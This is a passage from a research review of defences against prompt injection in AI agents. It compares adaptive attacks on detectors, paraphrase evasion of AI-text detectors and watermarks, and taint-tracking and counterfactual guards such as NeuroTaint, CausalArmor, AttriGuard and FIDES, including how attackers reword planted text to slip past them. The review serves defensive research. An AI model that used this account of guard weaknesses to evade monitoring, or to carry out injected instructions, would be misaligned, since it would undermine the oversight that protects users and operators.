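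Successful searches were short, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence. In the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attacked, at least one human participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. Yet most individual attempts failed. In the contest against PromptGuard, between 1 and 24 per cent of submissions worked, depending on the model. These results support the objection to the counting argument, which is that most variants don't work, but they also show that this helps little if an attacker can try again.

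### What follows for fixed patterns?

None of the twelve defences was a fixed list of patterns, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't directly apply to such lists. The search also used each detector's confidence score to judge whether a revision was closer to evading detection. A pattern list may return only a yes or no, and an attacker who plants text on a web page may not see even that, which would slow blind probing. But if the list is public, the attacker can test phrasings against a private copy without probing the target's guard.

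Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office notes and didn't openly tell the model to disregard the user, so a list of override phrases would match little in them. Fixed patterns would therefore probably do no better than the detectors under the same attacks, although Nasr and colleagues didn't test this. Munirathinam's experiment with the synonym groups also suggests this, but it used only 20 attacks.

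In later work, adaptive attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several of the same defences, including PromptGuard, PIGuard and MELON, on a small open model. The highest attack success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. The adaptive rate is well below most of the figures from Nasr and colleagues, so success evidently depends on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust of the newest models resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, and 66 per cent at the full budget.

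One result favours fixed checks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before it reached the user, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. But filtering for known secrets is easier than detecting attack phrases, because a defender can know which secrets must not leave, or which account numbers the user supplied, but not how the next attacker will phrase a request.

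Fixed rules also need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules that a guard applies to an agent's actions.

### The case for keeping a list

Corll argues that the first check on incoming text has different requirements from later ones, because it runs on every request. It should be fast, always give the same result for the same text and be easy to inspect. The 75 patterns took less than a millisecond per text, while the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 took a median of 49 milliseconds. A pattern list also can't follow an instruction in the text it is checking, whereas a language model used as a judge might.

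Pattern detectors also stop attacks copied without changes. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, consider template attacks the most practical kind, because real attackers usually have limited computing power and know little about their target. They assume this rather than measure it, and their own adaptive attacks raised success rates up to nearly fivefold against particular defences. Nasr and colleagues likewise accept that detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but consider detectors useful only as part of a broader defence.

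Even a list that catches only copied attacks can raise false alarms, because security reports and training materials quote the same phrases. Corll tested classifiers on 2,386 harmless documents about security. A simple classifier that had caught 96 per cent of attacks in the main test wrongly flagged 52 per cent of these documents, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21 per cent. CloneGuard's developers also expect false alarms from their scanner, so they let users exempt files the users have reviewed.

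## What happened when paraphrase was tested on other text detectors?

Researchers have tested paraphrase far more often on detectors of AI-written text than on guards for agents. These detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They look for a model's habits of style, while taint inference looks for the wording of a particular source. Paraphrase can remove both kinds of evidence, though not always to the same degree.

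### One pass through a paraphraser

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues built an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translations of a paragraph have the same meaning in different words. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs, with settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder. They ran it once on passages of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of human texts.

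The table shows the recall of five detectors on texts by GPT-2 XL, a small early model. The light paraphrase setting changes roughly a fifth of the words, while the heavy setting changes roughly three fifths and also reorders the content.

| Detector | Original | Light setting | Heavy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
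| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 15.8% | 28.5% |

A watermark is a pattern that the model adds as it writes. At each step, a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, and the model picks green tokens more often. The detector counts the green tokens. The watermark resembles the marker that NeuroTaint appends to a source, but it is spread over the whole text, so a paraphraser can't just leave it out. Paraphrasing still weakens it, because each replacement word lands on either list by chance and the green count falls towards that of ordinary text.

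DetectGPT changes a few words of a text and measures how much less probable the result is under a language model. AI-written text usually loses more probability than human text, because models tend to generate probable words. DetectGPT detected almost no AI-written text after it was paraphrased at the heavy setting, even though 94 per cent of the paraphrases preserved the meaning well according to an automatic similarity measure. RankGen, which scores how well a passage continues a prompt, detected more paraphrases than originals. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrases being poorer continuations.

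Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, paraphrased the same text repeatedly. Five rounds reduced a watermark detector's recall from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent, again at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The rewriting degraded the text slightly. Across all rounds, human raters gave 70 per cent of DIPPER's paraphrases at least four out of five for preserving the content. A question-answering model got 95.5 per cent of its answers right from fifth-round texts, compared with 97 per cent from the original passages.

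An injected instruction can probably survive that much loss. An agent may also paraphrase text several times without an attacker asking, if it turns a page into notes, the notes into a memo and the memo into an email.

### Searching a store of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence similar to taint inference. The company that runs a model stores all of the model's output, and a detector searches this store for text similar to the passage being checked. With 15 million stored outputs, the detector found 97.3 per cent of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4 per cent in one based on Wikipedia, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

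They tried two search methods. One compared numerical representations of meaning, and the other, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. In a store of 9,000 outputs from three models, BM25 caught 95.2 per cent of the heavy paraphrases of GPT-2 XL texts, against 75.4 per cent for the comparison of meanings. The detector's final score was just the overlap in single words between the text and its best match.

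The word count worked on DIPPER's output because that output was not a full paraphrase in the sense used here. Around two fifths of the words stayed, and in a 300-token passage these probably include names and technical terms. A guard that compares an agent's long memo with the pages it read might work in the same way, even if the memo repeats no run of words from those pages.

Retrieval worked less well on short texts. When Krishna and colleagues cut the paraphrases to 20 tokens and searched 2 million stored outputs, BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases. Recall rose quickly with length and began to level off at 50 tokens. The invoice sentence, at twelve words, is shorter than the 20-token paraphrases.

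Unlike this detector, a guard for an agent searches only the pages the agent has read, so it finds fewer accidental matches and can use a lower threshold. In the experiment, recall on the Wikipedia collection was 90 per cent with 1 million stored outputs, about ten points higher than with 15 million. But a small store doesn't help if the paraphrase keeps no distinctive word.

Repeated paraphrase weakened this defence too. Sadasivan and colleagues report that the search found almost every text after one round but fewer than about 60 per cent after five. They also used the store to make innocent writers look guilty, which worked every time. If someone has the model paraphrase a student's essay, the paraphrase enters the store, and the detector then matches the student's original to it. An attacker could try something similar on taint inference by filling a web page with a company's standard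 phrases, so that the company's ordinary emails appear to come from an untrusted source.

### Newer detectors and newer paraphrasers

By 2026, one pass through DIPPER was no longer enough to defeat most detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on texts by eleven models. They measured recall at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human text. AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) explain in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* that AUROC averages over all thresholds, so some researchers prefer recall at a fixed false alarm rate when a false accusation does serious harm.

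Paraphrase raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at the 1 per cent threshold. Three of the five were versions of one method, Fast-DetectGPT. The AUROC of Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related models, rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while its recall fell from 74 to 68 per cent. Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphraser leaves its own traces and makes the scores of AI texts more alike. More of the texts then look somewhat machine-written, but fewer score high enough to cross a strict threshold.

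The gain in AUROC disappeared when the human texts were paraphrased as well. Binoculars then flagged 14 per cent of the human texts, and its AUROC fell to 0.81, below its starting value. This second comparison is the relevant one for agents because they rewrite both harmless and hostile pages. Traces of rewriting would show only that a model wrote the email, which was already known.

Paraphrasers trained to evade detectors still succeed. Shill and Nandi cite one, by Ranganath and Ramesh, that reduced average recall to 0.1 per cent at the same false alarm rate. In *GradEscape* (2025), Meng, Fan and colleagues trained a rewriting model against particular detectors. It outperformed DIPPER, a model about eighty times its size, and got past two commercial detectors 62 per cent of the time on average, at a query cost of ten dollars.

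Researchers have also used paraphrase as a defence, rewriting every text before the detector scores it. Meng and colleagues report that this cut their own attack's success rate to 20 per cent. Shill and Nandi found that it made detection worse, lowering Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on paraphrased ones. Much of the difference is probably due to the different attacks. Meng and colleagues were undoing small changes aimed at a detector, while DIPPER changes a text so much that little of the original style is left to recover.

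The most damaging edit depends on what a detector measures. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the recall of Binoculars to 30 per cent, far more than a pass through DIPPER did, because the synonyms were less probable than the words the model had picked. Taint inference would be less affected by this edit, because about half of all word triples stay intact if the replacements fall at random. Conversely, changing the word order can break up the runs of words that a text comparison needs, even if every word remains probable.

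Detectors of AI text also react to factors unrelated to authorship. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, kept the model and the task fixed and changed only the task's wording. The scores of all four detection methods shifted, three towards "human" and one towards "machine". Taint inference avoids this error because it compares the output with a source and doesn't rely on assumptions about how models write.

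### A ceiling for any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector, however clever. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between AI text and human text. Take any set of texts, and compare the probability that an AI text belongs to it with the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The limit is

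AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The texts that a detector flags form a set, so its recall can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV, and recall can't exceed 1. The best possible curve of recall against false alarm rate therefore starts at height TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area under this curve is the highest possible AUROC. The part of the unit square above the curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the formula.

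At TV = 0.2 the ceiling is 0.68, and a detector with a strict threshold that keeps false alarms to 1 per cent can catch at most 21 per cent of AI texts. For it to catch 90 per cent at that false alarm rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, based on small artificial languages and estimates for GPT-2. They concede that it is very hard to measure for real text. Later results don't fully fit the assumption. In tests by Shill and Nandi, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly but scored 0.43, worse than guessing, on texts that an older model called MPT produced by random sampling. Every perfect score involved a model that always picked the most probable word, which explains part of the difference, but a more capable model still doesn't automatically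 write more like a person.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to emails that an untrusted page has influenced and emails that it hasn't. It limits how well a guard that reads only the email can tell the two apart, and an attacker can lower that limit by planting a request that produces a routine-looking email.

A taint tracker has the page as well as the email. Krishna and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't apply to their search of stored outputs, because the search doesn't depend on how human the text looks. Strictly, the theorem still applies, but to pairs of page and email, which are at least as far apart as the emails alone and often much further. An email about duplicates of bills may look ordinary until someone reads it next to a page that asks for copies of invoices. A guard that only matches words can use little of this extra evidence.

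### More samples, better detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling applies to a single sample. If a detector has n independent texts, all by a person or all by a model, it can combine weak evidence from each. The distance between the two possible collections grows with n and approaches 1, however close the single texts are, as long as they aren't identical in distribution. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC ε grows in proportion to

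(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − ε)).

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. For example, if a detector's scores followed two normal distributions with the same spread, it would need about 13 samples to reach an AUROC of 0.9 at a TV of 0.2, and about 52 at a TV of 0.1.

In one experiment, paraphrase lowered detection by about 15 per cent, but longer texts remained easier to detect than shorter ones. In another, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same kind of author instead of one. If scores are normally distributed, two independent passages would raise it only to about 0.81, so part of the gain probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from the larger training set that pairing creates.

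*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) surveys both results and points out that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. The reply's main example is a Twitter account, which may supply hundreds of posts by the same author. An injection may affect only one sentence, and the guard has to classify it before the email is sent. Splitting the sentence into words doesn't produce independent samples, because each word depends on the others. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent texts, which require more samples.

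The guard would also have to identify which samples belong together. An email shaped by an injection is mixed in with many harmless ones, and combining them all would obscure the evidence. Combining samples could work against a mass attacker if a provider compared what many agents wrote after reading the same page, but it helps little against someone who writes one page for one target.

### Two filters that look for copied wording

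Detectors of AI text judge style. Two other filters search for copied text, as taint inference does, and rewording got past both.

The first deals with passages that language models sometimes memorise and reproduce from their training data, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every output exactly matching a stretch of the training data, but the model still leaked memorised information. Slightly changing the prompts to ask for another style was enough to extract it. In some cases the original prompts also worked, probably because the model gave a close copy when it could no longer give an exact one. An agent's ordinary rewording evades taint inference in the same way.

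The second filter protects tests of language models. A model trained on the test questions gets a misleadingly high score, so developers remove any training text that shares runs of words with a test, a method closely related to counting word triples. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that when the questions were reworded before this filtering, models trained on them matched the scores of GPT-4, a far stronger model, on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

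Word overlap also produced false alarms in that study. The filter can flag a multiple-choice question as a copy of a different one because both list the same answers in the same arrangement. The study's own detection tool found previously unreported contamination in widely used training sets.

This is the closest parallel to prompt injection, because a language model can follow a reworded instruction just as it can learn from a reworded question. One difference is that a model in training sees many examples, while an agent may read an instruction only once.

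## Can a detector that compares meaning close the gap?

A full paraphrase keeps the meaning of its source, so a guard could compare meanings when the wording no longer matches. NeuroTaint, an auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, does this using the log of a finished run. It applies up to five checks to every sink, starting with the one that needs the least computation and stopping when one finds a link to a source.

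The first two checks, the planted marker and the longest common subsequence, compare wording. Cai and colleagues added the other three for text that has been reworded.

### Turning meaning into numbers

The third check uses sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the check measures the angle between two arrows. For a source s and a tool call t with embeddings e(s) and e(t), the cosine similarity is

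cos(s, t) = e(s) · e(t) / (‖e(s)‖ ‖e(t)‖).

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. NeuroTaint normally infers taint at a score of 0.60 or above. The paraphrased invoice email should score high because it describes the same act as the source sentence, and a translation of that sentence should too.

A long page dilutes this signal. Suppose, as a simplification, that a page's arrow is the sum of its sentences' arrows, which all have the same length, and that the sentences are unrelated. If the email matches one of n sentences perfectly, its similarity to the whole page is 1/√n. That is 0.71 for two sentences, 0.58 for three, which is already below the threshold, and 0.14 for fifty. Real embedding models don't simply add sentences up, but Cai and colleagues describe the same effect.

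The fourth check therefore cuts the source into chunks of a few sentences and looks for the one that best matches the email. This finds a single planted paragraph in a long report. It works less well if the request is spread over several chunks, none of which resembles the email by itself. More chunks mean more chances of an accidental match. If each unrelated chunk had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold, independently of the others, a page of 200 chunks would produce at least one false match 18 per cent of the time.

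Comparing meanings can't replace comparing exact values. A forged invoice that differs from the genuine one only in its account number has almost the same meaning, so the two embeddings are probably very close.

### Would the agent have acted anyway?

Comparing wording or meaning doesn't help detect control influence, where a source affects an action but none of its content appears there. NeuroTaint's fifth check handles this with a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as a notice that the search found nothing, and a language model judges whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. If not, NeuroTaint counts the source as having influenced the call.

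In an example from Cai and colleagues, an email posing as a policy update makes an agent forward a customer's message to an outside address. The forwarded message is ordinary and has no overlap with the policy email, but without that email the agent has no reason to forward anything.

The test compares two actions, so it doesn't need any shared wording. The planted text could be in another language, or just a number in a table. Rewording alone shouldn't defeat a perfect version of the test, because if a text makes the agent act, removing it will change what the agent does. If rewording weakens the text so much that removing it changes nothing, the text usually had no effect.

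NeuroTaint neutralises sources one at a time, so it misses the influence of two sources that would each cause the action alone. If the supplier's page and a stored note both contain an instruction to send the same email, the agent still sends it when either one is removed, and the test finds no influence from either. If the agent acts only because it read both texts, removing either one changes the action, and NeuroTaint reports both.

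The language model that acts as judge can also be wrong. In their example, Cai and colleagues describe NeuroTaint as querying the agent again, but in the prompt they print, a model has to predict what the agent would do. That prediction may be wrong if the agent behaves differently from the judge. Cai and colleagues also warn against treating the judge's self-reported confidence as a calibrated probability. The judge reads the original history, including the untrusted text, so an attacker could put instructions to the judge in that text.

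Even a correct verdict shows only that outside content influenced the agent's action. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language determines who gets the email, as the user wanted. A taint tracker should report that flow, but a guard that blocked it would keep the agent from completing the task.

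### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built for 20 open-source agent frameworks. Untrusted content reaches or influences a sink in half of the scenarios. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted a flow as detected if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three runs. For comparison, they ran FIDES, the system based on source and sink labels.

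| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real flow, recoverable from:** | | | |
| Planted marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Comparison by chunks | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Counterfactual test | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| **No flow:** | | | |
| Source and sink both occur | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean run | 40 | 0 | 0 |
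| Output shares the source's topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output comes from the model's own knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921. FIDES had a recall of 0.540 and a precision of 0.505. NeuroTaint's recall was 0.882 on the 85 flows that depended on similar meaning and 0.925 on the 40 that needed the counterfactual test. Comparing meanings therefore recovers many flows that a text comparison would miss.

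Ten of the 13 misses were in the group that depended on meaning, and the other three were cases of control influence. Of the ten, seven involved several rounds of rewriting, two involved text reused in a later session or by another agent, and one was a borderline case. Each rewrite can move the text a little further from the source until the similarity drops below the threshold.

These results are for ordinary rewriting, as nobody revised the planted texts to get past NeuroTaint. Cai and colleagues also wrote both the detector and the test, though they fixed the labels before comparing the two systems, and two of them reviewed every scenario template. NeuroTaint's large advantage over FIDES has appeared only on TaintBench. On two older benchmarks by other researchers, the two systems scored the same (ToolEmu) or almost the same (InjecAgent). Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than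 flows, however, so they are a poor test of what NeuroTaint does.

One setting also makes the low number of false alarms harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues write that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95, but they don't explain which policies these were. If they were the settings for the harmless scenarios, the threshold depended on the scenarios' correct labels, and the single false alarm among 140 scenarios is weak evidence of how NeuroTaint would perform on unlabelled runs.

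NeuroTaint's recall also depended on the agent's model, falling to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models refusing some suspicious requests before they reach a sink. The benchmark still counted these scenarios as real flows, so it recorded misses where there may have been no flow to detect.

NeuroTaint audits a run after it has ended, so it can report the supplier's influence on an email but can't stop the email. The delay is due more to this design than to slow processing, since the audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution.

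### Similar meaning and common origin

All 14 scenarios in which the output merely shared the source's topic each set off a false alarm. FIDES flagged only nine of them, although it had far more false alarms overall.

Similarity can't establish origin, because two texts about the same thing resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. Suppose the user asks the agent to email the accounts department that records staff should get duplicates of all bills. The agent then reads the supplier's page, which happens to contain a request for copies of every invoice. The agent's email closely resembles the page, but the instruction in it came from the user. The same email would have the same embedding if the page had caused it.

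Many agents routinely write about the same topic as the pages they read. An agent asked to write about invoices reads pages about invoices, so its output will usually resemble them. TaintBench included only fourteen harmless scenarios with a shared topic, 7 per cent of its harmless half, and NeuroTaint flagged all of them. If such scenarios had made up half of the harmless ones, and NeuroTaint had made errors at the same rates, it would have raised about 101 false alarms and its precision would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.65. Fourteen scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but NeuroTaint would probably raise many false alarms if it monitored a research assistant.

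A higher threshold reduces such alarms but misses more paraphrases. NeuroTaint already requires a similarity of 0.85 for text that the agent retrieved from a document store or memory, presumably because retrieval selects on-topic text. With the reported settings, it still missed real flows after repeated rewriting and flagged outputs that only shared a topic. If the similarity score caused both kinds of error, the scores of real and false flows overlap, and no single threshold would separate them. The ceiling on AUROC applies to these scores too. When Cai and colleagues varied the thresholds slightly, precision and recall traded off against each other, and their combined measure stayed roughly stable.

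A guard could also compare the output with the user's request and raise an alarm only if the output matches the page more closely than it matches the request. This would help when the user supplied the content, but not when the user named only a topic and the model filled in the rest from its training.

Cai and colleagues instead had a language model review the 203 flagged flows and decide whether each action was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and only eight of the 187 real flows, whereas GPT-4.1 mini dismissed 61 real ones. The instructions made the task easier, though, because they told the reviewer to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive content. The reviewer also judged whether an action was harmful, not where its content came from, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can distinguish text with the same origin from text on the same topic.

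### Measuring influence before the action

Other researchers have built counterfactual tests into guards that run before a tool call takes effect. These guards differ mainly in what they remove and how they measure the result. MELON, for instance, removes the user's request.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the user's request and each tool result in turn. For a proposed action Y and a context C, the influence of a part X is

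Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X),

where P is the probability that a model assigns to the action. Suppose the agent proposes to email an outsider with a probability of 0.8. If removing the supplier's page lowers this to 0.02, the page has an influence of log(0.8/0.02), or 3.7. If removing the user's request lowers it only to 0.7, the request has an influence of 0.13. In its default setting, CausalArmor intervenes when an untrusted text has more influence than the user. Another model then removes the instructions from that text, and the agent decides again.

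This replaces the judge's prediction with a measurement, though the model measured isn't always the agent itself. Commercial models often don't expose the probabilities, so Kim and colleagues computed them with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model. They found that models with more than 12 billion parameters worked almost perfectly as substitutes, while smaller ones missed more attacks.

CausalArmor also hides the reasoning the agent wrote after the first suspicious text. An agent that has already written down a reason for the attacker's action may repeat it even when the original instruction is gone. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29 to 1.75 per cent.

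Repeated text remains a problem. If two pages contain the same request, removing one might lower the probability only from 0.8 to 0.75, an influence of 0.06. CausalArmor would then flag that page only if the user's request had even less influence. Kim and colleagues concede that an attacker could in theory spread the influence across so many texts that no single one stands out. They argue that this is hard to do in ordinary language and suggest testing groups of texts together.

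They also prove a bound on the attacker's chances. Over T steps with m harmful actions available, the probability that the agent takes any of them is at most

T · m · exp(−(β + γ)).

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the suspect text is gone, and γ is the extra margin in favour of the right action after cleaning. For ten steps and five harmful actions, β + γ must be at least 8.5 to keep the probability below 1 per cent. The proof assumes that the cleaning works, which an attacker would try to prevent. Kim and colleagues also don't measure γ directly for every harmful action.

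### Weakening the text and keeping the facts

Removing an entire page also removes facts that the agent needs. The agent may then no longer make a legitimate tool call, and the guard would wrongly flag that call as an attack. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, keeps the facts and weakens any text that might act as a command. It uses a language model to rewrite structured data as plain sentences and to turn "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says to send the report. In the strictest setting, it also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

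At each step, AttriGuard runs the agent a second time with the rewritten text but the same past actions, so that small differences don't build up over a long task. It allows a proposed call if the second run produces the same one. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still serves the user's task. AttriGuard blocks a call to any tool that the second run doesn't use.

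The original run continues with the unaltered text, which helps the agent complete ordinary work. In one experiment, it completed 71 per cent of harmless tasks this way and 62 per cent when it had only the rewritten text. Stronger rewriting also stopped more attacks of one fixed kind: 12 per cent succeeded when AttriGuard changed only the structure of the text, and none did when it also removed direct address.

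Across four models and four kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. But He and colleagues excluded 62 of 944 attack cases, mainly because the user had explicitly left the decision to untrusted text, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker could edit. AttriGuard also blocked some legitimate calls. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, one open model completed roughly 20 per cent fewer tasks with the guard, even without an attack.

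### Using similarity only to narrow the search

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings in a more limited role. Before each step, the agent predicts which one to three tools it may need next. If it then picks a tool it didn't predict, ActGuard retrieves the five chunks of untrusted text most similar to the proposed call, using the same embedding model as NeuroTaint. It hides each chunk in turn and measures whether the unexpected tool becomes less probable relative to the expected one.

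An expected tool can still receive a malicious address, so ActGuard also searches for the source of the call's arguments. A language model then examines the retrieved chunks and their neighbours, and ActGuard hides only those that the model classifies as malicious. The search may return a page that shares the email's topic, but ActGuard doesn't hide a page for similarity alone.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks than AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 51 to 2 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. The agent also completed 48 per cent of its users' tasks under attack, up from 35 per cent. On a subset of the tasks, the attack success rate rose from 3 to 12.5 per cent without the similarity search, and to 24.5 per cent without the check on arguments. The last result supports treating addresses and other exact values separately.

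As in NeuroTaint, a higher threshold sends fewer harmless chunks to the language model but lets more attacks through. The choice of model also matters. All four that Wang and colleagues tried caught at least 97 per cent of the malicious chunks, but only 69 per cent of the chunks GPT-4o mini flagged were malicious, compared with 87.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini. With GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 24 per cent of its tasks under attack, fewer than with no guard.

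ActGuard merges near-identical chunks before it measures their influence, which should help when an attacker repeats the same request. When Wang and colleagues planted more and more copies of an attack, the attack success rate didn't rise, although the agent completed fewer tasks because it used up its attempts. An instruction addressed to the judging model didn't help the attacker either. Both tests used attacks written in advance to target a known weakness, which are easier to withstand than a search that keeps revising the text.

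### Tests with attackers who adapt

He and colleagues modelled such a search on the one by Nasr and colleagues and ran it against AttriGuard. A language model revised the planted text, using a description of the guard and information about which calls the guard had blocked. It had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases. AttriGuard ran in its strictest setting, one level stricter than in the main tests.

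| Guard | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adaptive attack, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 5% | 52% | 56% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 30% | 41% |
| MELON | 0% | 82% | not tested |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | 10% |

PromptArmor uses a language model to remove instructions from untrusted text. MELON did about as badly as it had in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so comparing actions doesn't by itself make a counterfactual test robust. With 500 attempts per case, the attack success rate against MELON rose to 90 per cent, while the rate against AttriGuard stayed the same.

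The attack succeeded against AttriGuard in four of 61 cases (7 per cent), so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 per cent. He et al. designed both the guard and their version of the attack. Some revised texts were worded to stop the rewriting model from changing them, but none succeeded that way.

CausalArmor's test was less direct. It used DoomArena, a benchmark of customer service tasks in which a language model follows the conversation and writes injections to suit it. Kim and colleagues report that CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 89 to 4 per cent when the agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro. But they don't describe an attacker who knows the guard and revises the text to get past it.

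All successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The search had reduced the planted text to a hint that the site had more information. Looking up more information was a plausible part of the user's task, so the agent visited the site even after AttriGuard had rewritten the hint, and the call passed the test.

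## Do labels carried with the data survive rewording?

Text comparison and counterfactual tests are meant to detect whether a page influenced what an agent did. Taint propagation instead treats everything the model writes as influenced by everything it has already read, without examining the wording.

### Why a paraphrase can't remove a label

Suppose a model writes a text y after reading the inputs x₁ to xₙ. A tracker that applies Denning's rule conservatively gives y the most restrictive label among the inputs:

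cl(y) = cl(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ cl(xₙ).

The right-hand side contains the labels of the inputs but not the words of y, so any text the model writes from the same inputs gets the same label, whether it is a light edit, a full paraphrase or a translation. Repeated rewriting doesn't change this, because each version is an input to the next and passes on its label.

In the supplier's page example, the summary is untrusted because the page is. The page is still in context when the model writes the call to the mail tool, so the whole call is untrusted too, including the choice of tool and the recipient. The label therefore also covers control influence. If a planted line makes the agent email everyone in the user's address book, the call still has the page's label.

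The harmless email the user asked for gets the same label. A policy that allows only trusted calls to send mail would stop both.

The argument holds under three conditions. First, the tracker must follow every path from source to sink, including through notes the agent saves and rereads later, where labels can get lost. Second, someone must label the sources correctly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that labelling systems usually treat the user's input as trusted, which is wrong if somebody has tricked the user into pasting an attacker's text. Third, nothing may clear a label without authority.

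A developer can break the last two conditions by accident. Microsoft ships FIDES, the label-based system that Cai and colleagues compared with NeuroTaint, as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as untrusted by default, so the mistake blocks work but doesn't let an attack through. But developers can also declare a fixed label for a tool's output, which overrides the labels of its inputs. This option is meant for tools that fetch data. If a developer used it to declare a summarising tool's output trusted, every summary of the supplier's untrusted page would be labelled trusted.

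### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed FIDES to keep the labels while blocking less work. They built on developer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools but doesn't read untrusted text, while a second model reads the text but has no tools.

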